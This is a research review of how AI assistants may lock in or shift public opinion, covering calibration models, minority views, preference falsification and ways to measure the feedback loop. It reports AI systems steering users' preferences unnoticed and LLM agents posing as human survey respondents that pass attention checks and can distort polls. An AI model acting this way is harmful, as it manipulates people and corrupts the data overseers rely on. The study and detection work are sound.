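Public opinion can stay the same for decades because people keep reaching the same conclusion, or because nothing that might change their minds ever reaches them. Surveys would look the same in both cases. To judge whether a society could still change its mind, researchers need to look at three other things:

- how fast opinion responds to new reasons
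- whether minority views survive long enough to persuade other people
- whether people can see that others have changed their minds.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains why the first two matter. Mill thought people could rely on human judgement only because they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone isn't enough, because the meaning of most facts isn't obvious. Somebody has to bring them up and argue about what they mean, and that person often starts out in a minority. The third matters because many people keep quiet about a change of mind until they know others agree.

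### How fast opinion responds to new reasons

Suppose a convincing traffic study raises independent support for car-free streets from 40 to 60 percent, but the developer never updates a model that answers yes 40 percent of the time. Expressed support then rises no further than 60 − 20r percent, where r is the feedback strength. That is 56 percent when r is 0.2 and 44 percent when r is 0.8. If r is above one half, surveys never show a majority for the proposal, although 60 percent of people would support it without the model.

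Retraining on each new survey closes the gap:

| Rounds after the study | Frozen, r = 0.2 | Frozen, r = 0.8 | Retrained, r = 0.2 | Retrained, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 56 | 44 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 56 | 44 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 56 | 44 | 60.0 | 57.9 |

Retraining therefore turns a permanent gap into a delay. When independent opinion changes steadily instead of jumping, the delay has a simple formula. Let a be the age of the survey results that the model matches, and D the delay between independent and expressed opinion. The model trails independent opinion by a + D, and people give it a weight of r, so D = r × (a + D), or

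D = a × r / (1 − r).

With year-old results, the delay is three months at r = 0.2 and four years at r = 0.8. With five-year-old results, the delays are 15 months and 20 years. The persuasion experiments suggested an initial r of about 0.05 for a population in which one person in five consults a model about an issue. At that strength, even five-year-old results would delay opinion by only about three months.

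All of this assumes that people have an independent opinion to return to. Suppose instead that residents read the study once, change their minds, and from then on start each round from their current view. Support rises to 60 percent, and the old model pulls it back to 56 percent at r = 0.2, or 44 percent at r = 0.8. The next model is calibrated to this lower figure, so support stays there and retraining never closes the gap from 60 percent.

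Whether a society can still change its mind depends on whether the reasons for changing it keep affecting people. Residents of a noisy street get a new reason to want quiet every night, whereas someone who read about a study may remember only its conclusion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people checking facts and models acquiring abilities from sources other than humans could pull a population away from lock-in. Both could remind people of reasons they have forgotten.

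### Value-lock and today's models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave an early warning that a model trained on a fixed body of text can reinforce older, less inclusive views after a society has moved on. They called this value-lock. For example, the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement led to more articles about shootings of Black people, and a model trained on earlier text would have missed them.

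Bender and colleagues also argued that web text over-represents dominant views, partly because younger people and people in developed countries write more of it. Retraining on newer web text would bring a model up to date but could leave it with the same bias. A constant bias shifts opinion for as long as it lasts, however often the developer retrains the model.

Their warning came before developers regularly updated chat assistants, so it needed testing on newer models. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. For each country, they asked once without giving a year and again for each year the survey was conducted there, from about 1999 to 2023. They then plotted the real and estimated answers on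 two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance, equality and participation.

The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but with a lag of several years. They also understated how far countries had moved, and showed movement where there had been little. Of the 40 countries, ten had moved in a fairly consistent direction, four had barely moved, seven appeared to have reversed direction, and 19 had paths too uncertain to classify. The models rarely reproduced the reversals.

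*ChronoCulture* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models by comparing whole distributions of answers to the same question in different years. The models' estimates for different years stayed close together, and they captured the direction of large shifts better than their size. Naming the year in the prompt didn't reliably help. The gap was widest for political and economic topics and for many non-Western populations.

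There is also some evidence against a strong form of value-lock. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that models fit recent opinion better than older opinion, possibly because developers fine-tune them on feedback from people alive today. But the comparison covered only countries whose opinions the model already matched well. The three studies are compatible if models are only a few years out of date but represent change poorly.

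Daryani and colleagues and *ChronoCulture* tested models' knowledge of public opinion. Earlier evidence showed that models can describe opinion much more accurately than their own answers reflect it. A developer who calibrates a model directly to a new survey wouldn't have to rely on the model's knowledge of recent changes. But even the latest survey can be old. The World Values Survey took four waves to cover 1999 to 2023, so a model calibrated to every wave could still rely on answers that were six years old.

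The missing reversals may be more serious than the lag, because changing one's mind includes changing it back. Suppose support for car-free streets rises from 40 to 60 percent, then independent opinion falls to 50 percent after a disappointing trial. A lagging model still answers yes 60 percent of the time, and one that projects the old trend forward might do so 65 percent of the time. At r = 0.2, the first would keep expressed support at 52 percent and the second at 53 percent. The second model would be pushing opinion further along a trend that residents had already reversed.

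### Whether minority views last long enough to persuade

If a tenth of the population holds a view, a calibrated model gives that view in a tenth of its answers, and if support for the view doubles, the next model gives it twice as often. For example, if a tenth of people want to keep their streets as they are, someone who asks a calibrated model about car-free streets in ten separate conversations has a 65 percent chance of hearing the case for that view at least once, but would never hear it from a model that always gives the majority's answer.

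The majority-only model can also block a change that most people want. Suppose it opposes a reform as long as surveys show a majority against it. At r = 0.2, expressed support is only 80 percent of independent support, so independent support has to exceed 62.5 percent before a survey shows a majority in favour. The next model then supports the reform, and expressed support rises from 50 to 70 percent. Later models would oppose the reform again only if independent support fell below 37.5 percent. Between those two figures, the existing answer persists. If r is above one half, even unanimous independent support wouldn't change the answer, which is lock-in. A calibrated model has no such threshold, and this is the strongest argument that calibration preserves a society's capacity to change its mind.

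The more people hold a view, the more a calibrated model argues for it, whether or not they have good grounds. One objection is that this lets popularity stand in for reasons. But popularity determines only how often people hear an argument, and they can still judge the argument for themselves. Suppose 10 percent of people hold a view that is easier to argue for than the majority's. Everyone consults an assistant once a round. People who hear the case for the view they don't hold switch to that view with probability 0.3 if it is the minority's and 0.2 if it is the majority's, and otherwise everyone keeps their current view. The table compares three assistants, with the two probabilities swapped in the last column.

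| Assistant | Minority view is more persuasive | Minority view is less persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Always argues for the majority | Dies out | Dies out |
| Argues for each side in proportion to its support | Passes 50% after 23 rounds, then wins over nearly everyone | Dies out |
| Argues for each side half the time | Passes 50% after 6 rounds, then stops at 60% | Rises to 40% |

On these assumptions, calibration eventually favours the more persuasive argument, but slowly, because few people hear a new view while it is rare. An even-handed assistant spreads a persuasive minority view faster but also keeps an unpersuasive one going. Since inaccurate claims can be as persuasive as accurate ones, a false view could win in the same way.

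Mill would probably have thought proportional attention was not enough. On the great open questions of politics, such as property against equality, he thought the minority side deserved more encouragement because it represented neglected interests. He also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them, since only believers would make them as persuasive as possible. Language models have out-argued elite debaters, so they can now provide the persuasiveness he wanted without believing anything. They are worse at covering the full range of arguments. The models that Kim and colleagues tested missed many of the arguments that only one human writer had made, which matters because new ideas usually start with one person.

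Another objection is that reformers always face existing opinion in its current proportions. Someone who tries out a view held by a tenth of the public on a calibrated assistant will get a different answer nine times out of ten. The same would happen with random strangers, but people mostly talk to their own circle. Mill noted that "the world", whose judgement people readily trust, means for each of them their own party, church or class. An assistant calibrated to the whole country exposes them to views from outside that circle. It may be the only source of the minority's case for someone whose friends all belong to the majority, and it regularly presents opposing views to reformers who mostly talk to each other.

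Whether reformers can withstand this matters because a small, determined group can sometimes change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large the group has to be. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired participants at random, showed each pair a face and asked both people to name it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added a few confederates who kept using a new one.

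In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, the new name failed to spread. The few participants who adopted it eventually went back to the old one, and on average only 6 percent were using it in the final round. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, the new name spread to between 72 and 100 percent of participants, and in one trial a single extra confederate was enough to make it spread.

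Centola and colleagues emphasise that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent, and in their theory the figure depends on how many past encounters people remember. Their participants also had a financial incentive to agree and no reason to care which name won. Opinions about abortion or taxes are different, because people can hold them without matching anyone else.

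The experiment is still useful for comparing assistants. A perfectly calibrated assistant would use the new name as often as a random partner did, so replacing some of the partners with such an assistant would make little difference. But if one partner in five were an assistant that always used the most common name, confederates would have to make up at least 31 percent of the group for participants to meet the new name as often as they did at 25 percent.

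A calibrated assistant could weaken a minority less visibly, by wearing down its commitment. Suppose 25 percent of residents campaign for a reform, and everyone switches to the assistant's answer with probability 0.2. In any round, 15 percent of the campaigners then argue for something else, leaving only about 21 percent of residents as campaigners who have held firm. Surveys still show 25 percent support because other residents have switched to the reform, but these new supporters may not defend it. The largest minority that failed in the naming experiment was also 21 percent, although the comparison is loose. Campaigners are probably harder to move than the average participant in a persuasion experiment, and the confederates in the naming experiment held firm because the researchers had told them to.

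### Whether people can see that others have changed

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people who were working for them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told close associates that the Shah would survive.

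Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. When people decide what to say in public, they consider both how others will reward or punish them for taking a side and the psychological discomfort of misrepresenting their own view. The rewards grow with the number of people already on that side, and the discomfort grows with the gap between the public statement and the private preference. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the public that must already support the opposition before they would join it. Those who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

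Suppose 60 of a city's 100 residents privately want car-free streets. Ten say so whatever happens. Another twenty would say so if they thought at least 15 percent of residents publicly agreed, and the other thirty would if they thought at least 25 percent did. Public support stays at 10 percent, and the proposal looks hopeless. If a well-attended rally then raises perceived support by five points, to 15 percent, the twenty speak up. That raises actual public support to 30 percent, so the thirty speak up too, bringing it to 60 percent.

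The effect of a calibrated assistant depends on which opinions the developer uses. A model calibrated to public posts would argue for car-free streets in one answer out of ten, which would help keep the other fifty supporters quiet. The objection that calibration replaces private opinion with stated opinion is therefore sound when applied to training on posts. A model calibrated to an anonymous survey would argue for the proposal in six answers out of ten, if people answered the survey honestly. They may not if they distrust the pollster, and any views they hide from the survey will also be missing from the model.

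Even a model that gives each view as often as the public holds it does little to make a change in opinion visible, because each user hears one answer at a time. Someone who asked the same question in 20 separate conversations would hear a view with 10 percent support about twice, and one with 20 percent support about four times. Chance often produces differences of that size, so the user couldn't reliably tell that support had doubled. An assistant that reported the percentages would show the increase immediately. In the example, it would tell residents that 60 percent of them privately want the change, which would give all the hidden supporters reason to speak. Distributional pluralism therefore does worse than an ordinary published poll at making change visible, although polls sometimes make people conform.

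Kuran's theory also shows why the speed of change is a poor guide to open-mindedness. As the Shah's defeat began to look likely, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini's side. Public opinion changed quickly, but some of those people may have changed only what they said. Similarly, if expressed opinion swings after a new model is released, people might have been persuaded by good arguments, or they might be repeating the model's new recommendations.

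Stability is just as ambiguous. It can hide dissent, as it did in Iran, or mean that a society has settled a question correctly. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, which he considered healthy where the doctrines were true and dangerous where they were false. Qiu and colleagues describe lock-in as a state where some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away. By that description alone, the belief that the Earth orbits the Sun would be locked in. It differs from a dogma because astronomers would give it up if the evidence turned against it. Testing for lock-in therefore requires giving people a new reason to change their minds and recording how they respond.

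### Which changes count as a society's own

A society that responds quickly to an assistant's arguments may be learning, or the assistant may be steering it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines this problem for individuals. It represents a person's preferences as a function that scores an AI system's actions, and lets those actions change the function.

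In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but once exposed he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. No course of action is best by both sets of preferences. Most people feel that Bob's original preferences should count, but the mathematics gives no reason to favour them. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence with the same structure can also seem desirable, as when Bob dreads a history course and is later glad he took it. Measurements of r and of opinion shares have the same limitation, because they show how far opinion moved but not whether the influence was legitimate.

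The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, and finds that all of them either encourage bad influence or rule out too much. Its framework might extend to the combined preferences of a group, which the authors suggest as future work. Five of the rules translate fairly naturally to public opinion:

| Preferences that count | Equivalent for public opinion | Problem |
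|---|---|---|
| Those people start with | Judge every later model by the first survey | Entrenches old views |
| Those people have at each moment | Judge each model by how well it pleases the current public | Rewards making the public easier to please |
| Those people end up with | Judge the model by the opinions it leaves behind | Approves of any influence that succeeds |
| Those people would have developed without the system | Calibrate to independent opinion | Gives up any improvement that AI could bring |
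| All of them | Allow a model only if earlier and later publics both prefer it to having none | Often allows nothing |

Value-lock can happen to an individual when a system keeps serving the wishes it first learned from him. If developers learn what Bob wants after he has become a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves those wishes will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking Bob again later may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is. Recalibration has the same problem when a population has no opinion independent of the model, since people in each new survey will approve of whatever views the last model left them with.

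Defenders of calibration could reply that its influence is legitimate because every answer comes from the society's own members. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing preferences if they develop differently than they would have without it, which lends this reply some support. When people switch to a calibrated model's answers at random, the share of people holding each opinion stays where it would have been, so by this definition the model hasn't influenced the public as a whole. It has still influenced the individuals who switched, and they might reasonably object, even though equal numbers moved in each direction.

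The fourth rule takes opinion without the system as its standard, but that opinion is also shaped by advertising, propaganda and the fear of disagreeing with neighbours, so a change isn't legitimate merely because no assistant was involved. The fifth rule avoids choosing between earlier and later opinions, but it would have obstructed some of the best changes in history. Many people in societies that accepted slavery would have rejected any influence that turned them against it, while their descendants are glad of that influence.

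These difficulties are a reason to judge how opinion changed rather than the result. Mill argued that people are justified in acting on an opinion only if others have had complete freedom to contradict it. By that standard, the dialogues that weakened belief in conspiracy theories could count as legitimate, because people heard evidence and could argue back. The opinion changes in the experiments with slanted writing assistants are harder to defend, because most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and so had no particular reason to look for the other side.

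People also have preferences about how others influence them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can express these preferences only indirectly, and suggest that stating them explicitly could help define legitimate influence. For example, the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme, but they often preferred paragraphs that did so. A developer who relied on users' choices would therefore permit influence that the same users reject when asked directly.

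## Ways to measure the loop and to weaken it

### Feedback strength from three successive models

A developer with records of past models could estimate the feedback strength r without running an experiment. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough. In the weighted average, independent opinion contributes the same amount every round, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one model's answer from the next. What remains is the previous change multiplied by r:

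r = (third answer − second answer) / (second answer − first answer).

Suppose the first model answers yes to a proposal 60 percent of the time, and the next two, each calibrated exactly to the latest survey, answer yes 44 and 40.8 percent of the time. The changes are −16 and −3.2 points, so r is −3.2 / −16 = 0.2. The first model accounts for 0.2 × 60 = 12 of the 44 points in the first survey. The other 32 come from independent opinion, which has a weight of 0.8, so independent support for the proposal must be 32 / 0.8 = 40 percent. The developer could skip the remaining rounds and release a model that answers yes 40 percent of the time.

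Hardt's full formula pools many questions and multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ if training includes the penalty δ. Pooling helps because surveys are noisy. With 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone gives the estimate in this example a standard error of about 0.14. Once opinion has settled, the differences between models are mostly noise, and the formula no longer estimates r correctly. If the true r were 0.2, the estimate would tend towards −0.4.

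The method also assumes that nothing else is changing opinion. Suppose a traffic study raises independent support from 40 to 44 percent between the two surveys. The third model then answers yes 44 percent of the time, so the second change is zero and r appears to be 0. If independent support had fallen to 36 percent instead, r would appear to be 0.4. A steady trend is even more misleading. If nobody listens to the model but independent support rises by 3 points a round, successive models answer yes 40, 43 and 46 percent of the time, and the formula gives an r of 1.

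Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when independent opinion or the feedback varies over time. Opinion on most political questions drifts, so a developer would also need a comparison group that hears the same news but uses a different model or no model.

### Comparing people who get different models

The simplest test is to withhold the assistant from a random group of users. This measures the effect of having it at all, provided that people who lose it don't switch to a competitor. A developer could avoid that problem by altering the assistant's answers instead. It could make the assistant argue for a proposal 10 percentage points more often for half its users, survey both halves later, and divide the difference in support by 10 percentage points to get r. News that reaches both halves equally doesn't affect the difference.

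Randomising individuals misses any influence that passes between them. If users repeat the assistant's arguments to friends in the other group, the two groups grow more alike and the estimate of r is too small. Staggered releases deal with this by randomising whole towns or regions, so that some get a new model months before others.

The main difficulty in measuring the loop is that the effect is probably small. If the population-wide r is about 0.05, as the persuasion experiments suggested, a new model that answers yes 10 percentage points more often would raise support by half a point. A survey would need about 157,000 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change on a single question. Pooling 100 such questions would reduce the number to about 1,600 per group if people's answers to different questions were unrelated. The real number would be larger because those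 answers are related and people in the same region resemble each other.

Outside researchers can change what appears in a volunteer's browser, even though they can't withhold or delay a company's product. *Out of Site* (2019) describes an early example, an extension that silently removed Wikipedia links from Google's results. Search performance often dropped substantially, which showed how much Google depended on Wikipedia. *Outer Limits* (2026) applies the idea to Reddit. Its server assigns each participant to a condition, and its Chrome extension replaces content on the page and records how the participant responds. Votes and comments go to the researchers instead of Reddit, so the experiment doesn't affect other users.

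*GPTFootprint* (2025) shows that an extension can also run alongside people's everyday use of ChatGPT. Its extension added a panel about environmental impact for seven days, while the researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome. None of these three projects rewrote a chatbot's answers. An extension that rewrote them could give each volunteer a different mix of opinions for months. It would miss conversations on phones. Researchers would also need consent to alter political advice, and asking for it might make volunteers more suspicious of the answers than ordinary users are.

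### Artificial answers in surveys

Even with an accurate estimate of r, the developer has no uninfluenced population to calibrate to. Surveys from before ChatGPT are out of date. People who never use assistants are an unusual group, and they talk to people who do. Some of the answers in ordinary surveys also now come from AI.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent built from OpenAI's o4-mini. It had an invented age, income and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When asked to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such respondents to distort a poll.

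Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where the operator tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also want researchers to distinguish automated respondents from people who get help with their answers. One author works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

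Measurements of both problems vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and flagged those who admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for fully automated respondents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The best of these analysed typing. Others used invisible instructions that only software would read, or questions that AI answers too well. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a preprint that used Prolific's own detection tool.

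| Source | Respondents | Sign of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by Westwood | Prolific, 2024 | Said they used AI for open-ended answers | 34.3% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Pasting or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Pasting or admission | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People surveyed in person | Failed at least one of five tests | 2.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | Failed at least one of five tests | 6.0% |
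| Zhang and colleagues | Qualtrics panel | Failed at least one of five tests | 19.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | Failed at least one of five tests | 41.0% |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | 12 survey companies | Flagged by Prolific's tool | under 1% |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Flagged by Prolific's tool | about 16% |

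Mechanical Turk did much worse than Prolific in these studies, but it's less clear how much of the flagged activity involves language models. The preprint's lead author, who works for Prolific, attributes most of it to old-fashioned scripts, because the flagged answers were poor and chatbots given the same survey did better than people. Prolific paid for that study, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't check its tool. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Prolific's failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of people surveyed in person.

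Detection currently works better than Westwood's results suggest. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that would evade detection, and the tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the survey. They never caught the agent built by a designer who knew all the tests. But that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That expense protects surveys against people trying to earn money, but less so against someone willing to pay to distort a poll.

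Surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, promoted partly on social media, that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The surveys that researchers have used for calibration are better protected. Pew, for example, recruits its American panel from a random sample of home addresses, so one person can't easily enrol hundreds of AI agents.

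Survey respondents who ask AI for help are harder to exclude than automated respondents, and their answers are less varied than other people's. Xu and Malkin found that each suspected AI answer covered more themes, but that these answers resembled one another more closely. Eleven percent of the suspected AI answers included a request that drone operators delete their data, compared with 30 percent of other answers. Suspected AI users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other respondents, though some may have clicked at random.

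Survey answers from AI agents strengthen the loop even if nobody changes their mind. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. Likewise, an agent that answers a question about street noise has no independent opinion and adds only the model's output. Suppose people give a calibrated assistant a weight of 0.05 in forming their opinions, and agents running on the same assistant supply 6 percent of survey answers. The assistant's weight in the survey results is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.11, roughly double its weight in people's opinions.

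### Panels that answer without assistance

Xu and Malkin tried two simple safeguards. Asking Prolific participants not to use AI reduced suspected use from 8 percent to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to about 28 percent, but 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. In later tests of AI agents, an explicit request for human answers made Claude refuse the survey in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30.

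The most reliable approach is to watch people answer. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, suggest live video sessions in which participants reply aloud, though this takes far more staff time. Such sessions would keep AI out of the survey, but participants' earlier AI use could still affect the answers they give without help, which Rilla and colleagues call residual spillover. They cite evidence that brief use of a language model reduces the diversity of people's later ideas.

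A randomly chosen panel could agree to avoid assistants for a year. Its answers would be closer to independent opinion than those of the general public, though its members would still hear from friends, colleagues and newspapers that use assistants. The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of how long the panel would have to wait for the effects of earlier conversations to fade. About 15 percent of a conversation's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. If the effect had kept shrinking as fast as in the first month, only about 1 percent would have remained after five months, so some of it seems to fade much more slowly.

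A developer could instead subtract the current model's influence mathematically. If a survey shows 44 percent support, the model answers yes 60 percent of the time, and r is 0.2, independent support is (44 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.8 = 40 percent. A moderate error in r changes the result only slightly. If the true r were 0.1, independent support would be 42.2 percent. But the formula removes only the current model's influence, so it counts any change that earlier models have already made to people's own views as independent opinion.

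### Mixing in fresh human data

Many developers train models partly on text that earlier models produced. Hardt analyses a model that learns each round from a mixture of fresh human data and the latest model's output, assuming unlimited data. Each round multiplies what remains of the initial error by the model-generated fraction of the data. If that fraction is 80 percent, a 10-point error shrinks to 8 points after one round and 1.1 points after ten.

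The share of fresh data can fall over time and the initial error will still disappear, as long as the share falls slowly enough. If it goes from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, the error eventually disappears. If it starts at a half and halves every round, 29 percent of the error remains forever. The error disappears exactly when the sum of the fresh shares over all future rounds grows without limit.

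Keeping old data slows the correction. Suppose each round adds 20 percent fresh and 80 percent generated data to a pool that the developer never empties, and the pool starts at the size of one round's additions. A 10-point error then falls only to 6.6 points after ten rounds and 4.3 after a hundred, because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. A pool that keeps all its old human answers will also lag behind real changes in opinion, because those answers reflect what people used to think.

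Hardt's result concerns the error a model starts with. If training adds a new 5-point bias every round, the error in the 80 percent mixture grows to 25 points. In Wang and colleagues' news experiment, keeping the original human text slowed the growth of bias but did not reverse it.

The fresh data must also be free of the model's influence. If people have a stable independent opinion and give the model a weight of 0.2, the damage is small: 1.7 points of the original error remain after ten rounds, compared with 1.1 if the model has no influence on their answers. The damage is larger if they have no independent opinion to return to. Suppose public support starts at 40 percent and the model's estimate starts at 50. Each round, people move a fifth of the way towards the model, and the next model learns from a mixture of 20 percent new survey answers and 80 percent generated data. The model and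 the public converge at 45.6 percent, so public opinion shifts by more than half of the model's initial error. Training on the new survey answers alone would have limited the shift to 2 points.

### Juries that follow changing values

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheaper way to keep a model up to date with changing values. Freedman published the first version in May 2026. It has three stages:

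1. The developer trains a small set of scoring functions on many people's choices between answers. A weighted sum of these functions represents each person's preferences, and only the weights differ between people.
2. When the model has to answer a question, it produces several candidates. A jury of these simulated people ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. At intervals, new people compare a few pairs of answers. The developer fits their weights, leaves the scoring functions unchanged, and adds them to the pool of potential jurors.

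An earlier version of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of users' preferences among model responses, together with simulated people from past centuries. In preliminary results, the choice of jurors and voting rule could substantially affect which answer won, particularly when jurors' preferences varied widely.

The October 2026 version drops PRISM and uses only simulated people, whose values Freedman specified by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Weights fitted to 20 comparisons per person ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one question in three. Someone therefore has to choose a rule, and that choice can decide which century's values win. On marriage, the mixed jury most often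 chose the 16th-century jury's favourite when only first choices counted, and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count, which awards points for every rank.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can fall behind the population. If the jury contains everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and values move by at most δ per round, then

distance from current values ≤ fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2.

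A longer window usually reduces sampling error by enlarging the jury, but it also keeps people whose values are out of date. With a five-round window, the last term is at most twice the change that can occur in one round.

This approach addresses value-lock, but it doesn't separate changes in values that people made for their own reasons from changes the model caused. Freedman deliberately makes no assumption about why values move. If a model has pushed nearly everyone to one view, a jury drawn from that public will vote for the same view, and the tracking error will be close to zero. Both tests used people whose values didn't respond to the model, so the tests couldn't reveal feedback.

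Voting adds its own risk because the jury picks one winner, which gives up distributional pluralism. With only two candidates, all four of Freedman's voting rules reduce to a simple majority, so the assistant, like the majority-only model described earlier, could block a reform that most people want. Letting one randomly drawn juror choose each answer would avoid this, but users would sometimes get an answer that most jurors dislike.

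### Showing reasons with shares, and using several models

An assistant could also decline to make recommendations on contested questions. If asked about car-free streets, it could report that residents split 60/30/10 and give the main reasons on each side. Users who know that an answer summarises public opinion have less reason to treat it as new evidence.

No experiment has tested presenting poll results together with reasons. The reasons could weaken the conformity that polls sometimes produce, or they could give people a justification for conforming. Since conversations with more factual claims are more persuasive, an assistant that supplied eight facts for one side and three for the other could shift opinion even if it reported the poll shares accurately. Giving each side a similar number of checkable claims would be a sensible precaution. A label alone probably wouldn't be enough, since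 Röttger and colleagues found that reranking the output worked better than warnings.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have a typical bias of 5 points. If their biases are unrelated, averaging the models reduces the typical bias to 2.2 points. If the biases have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 4.6 points. Current models seem closer to the second case, judging by the similar effects that Hewitt and colleagues measured and the shared arguments that Kim and colleagues found. Calibrating all of them to the same survey would give them another shared source of error.

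Differences between models could still help measure the loop. If a service assigned its users to different models at random, later surveys could show, for each question on which the models disagreed, whether users' opinions had moved towards their assigned model's answer.
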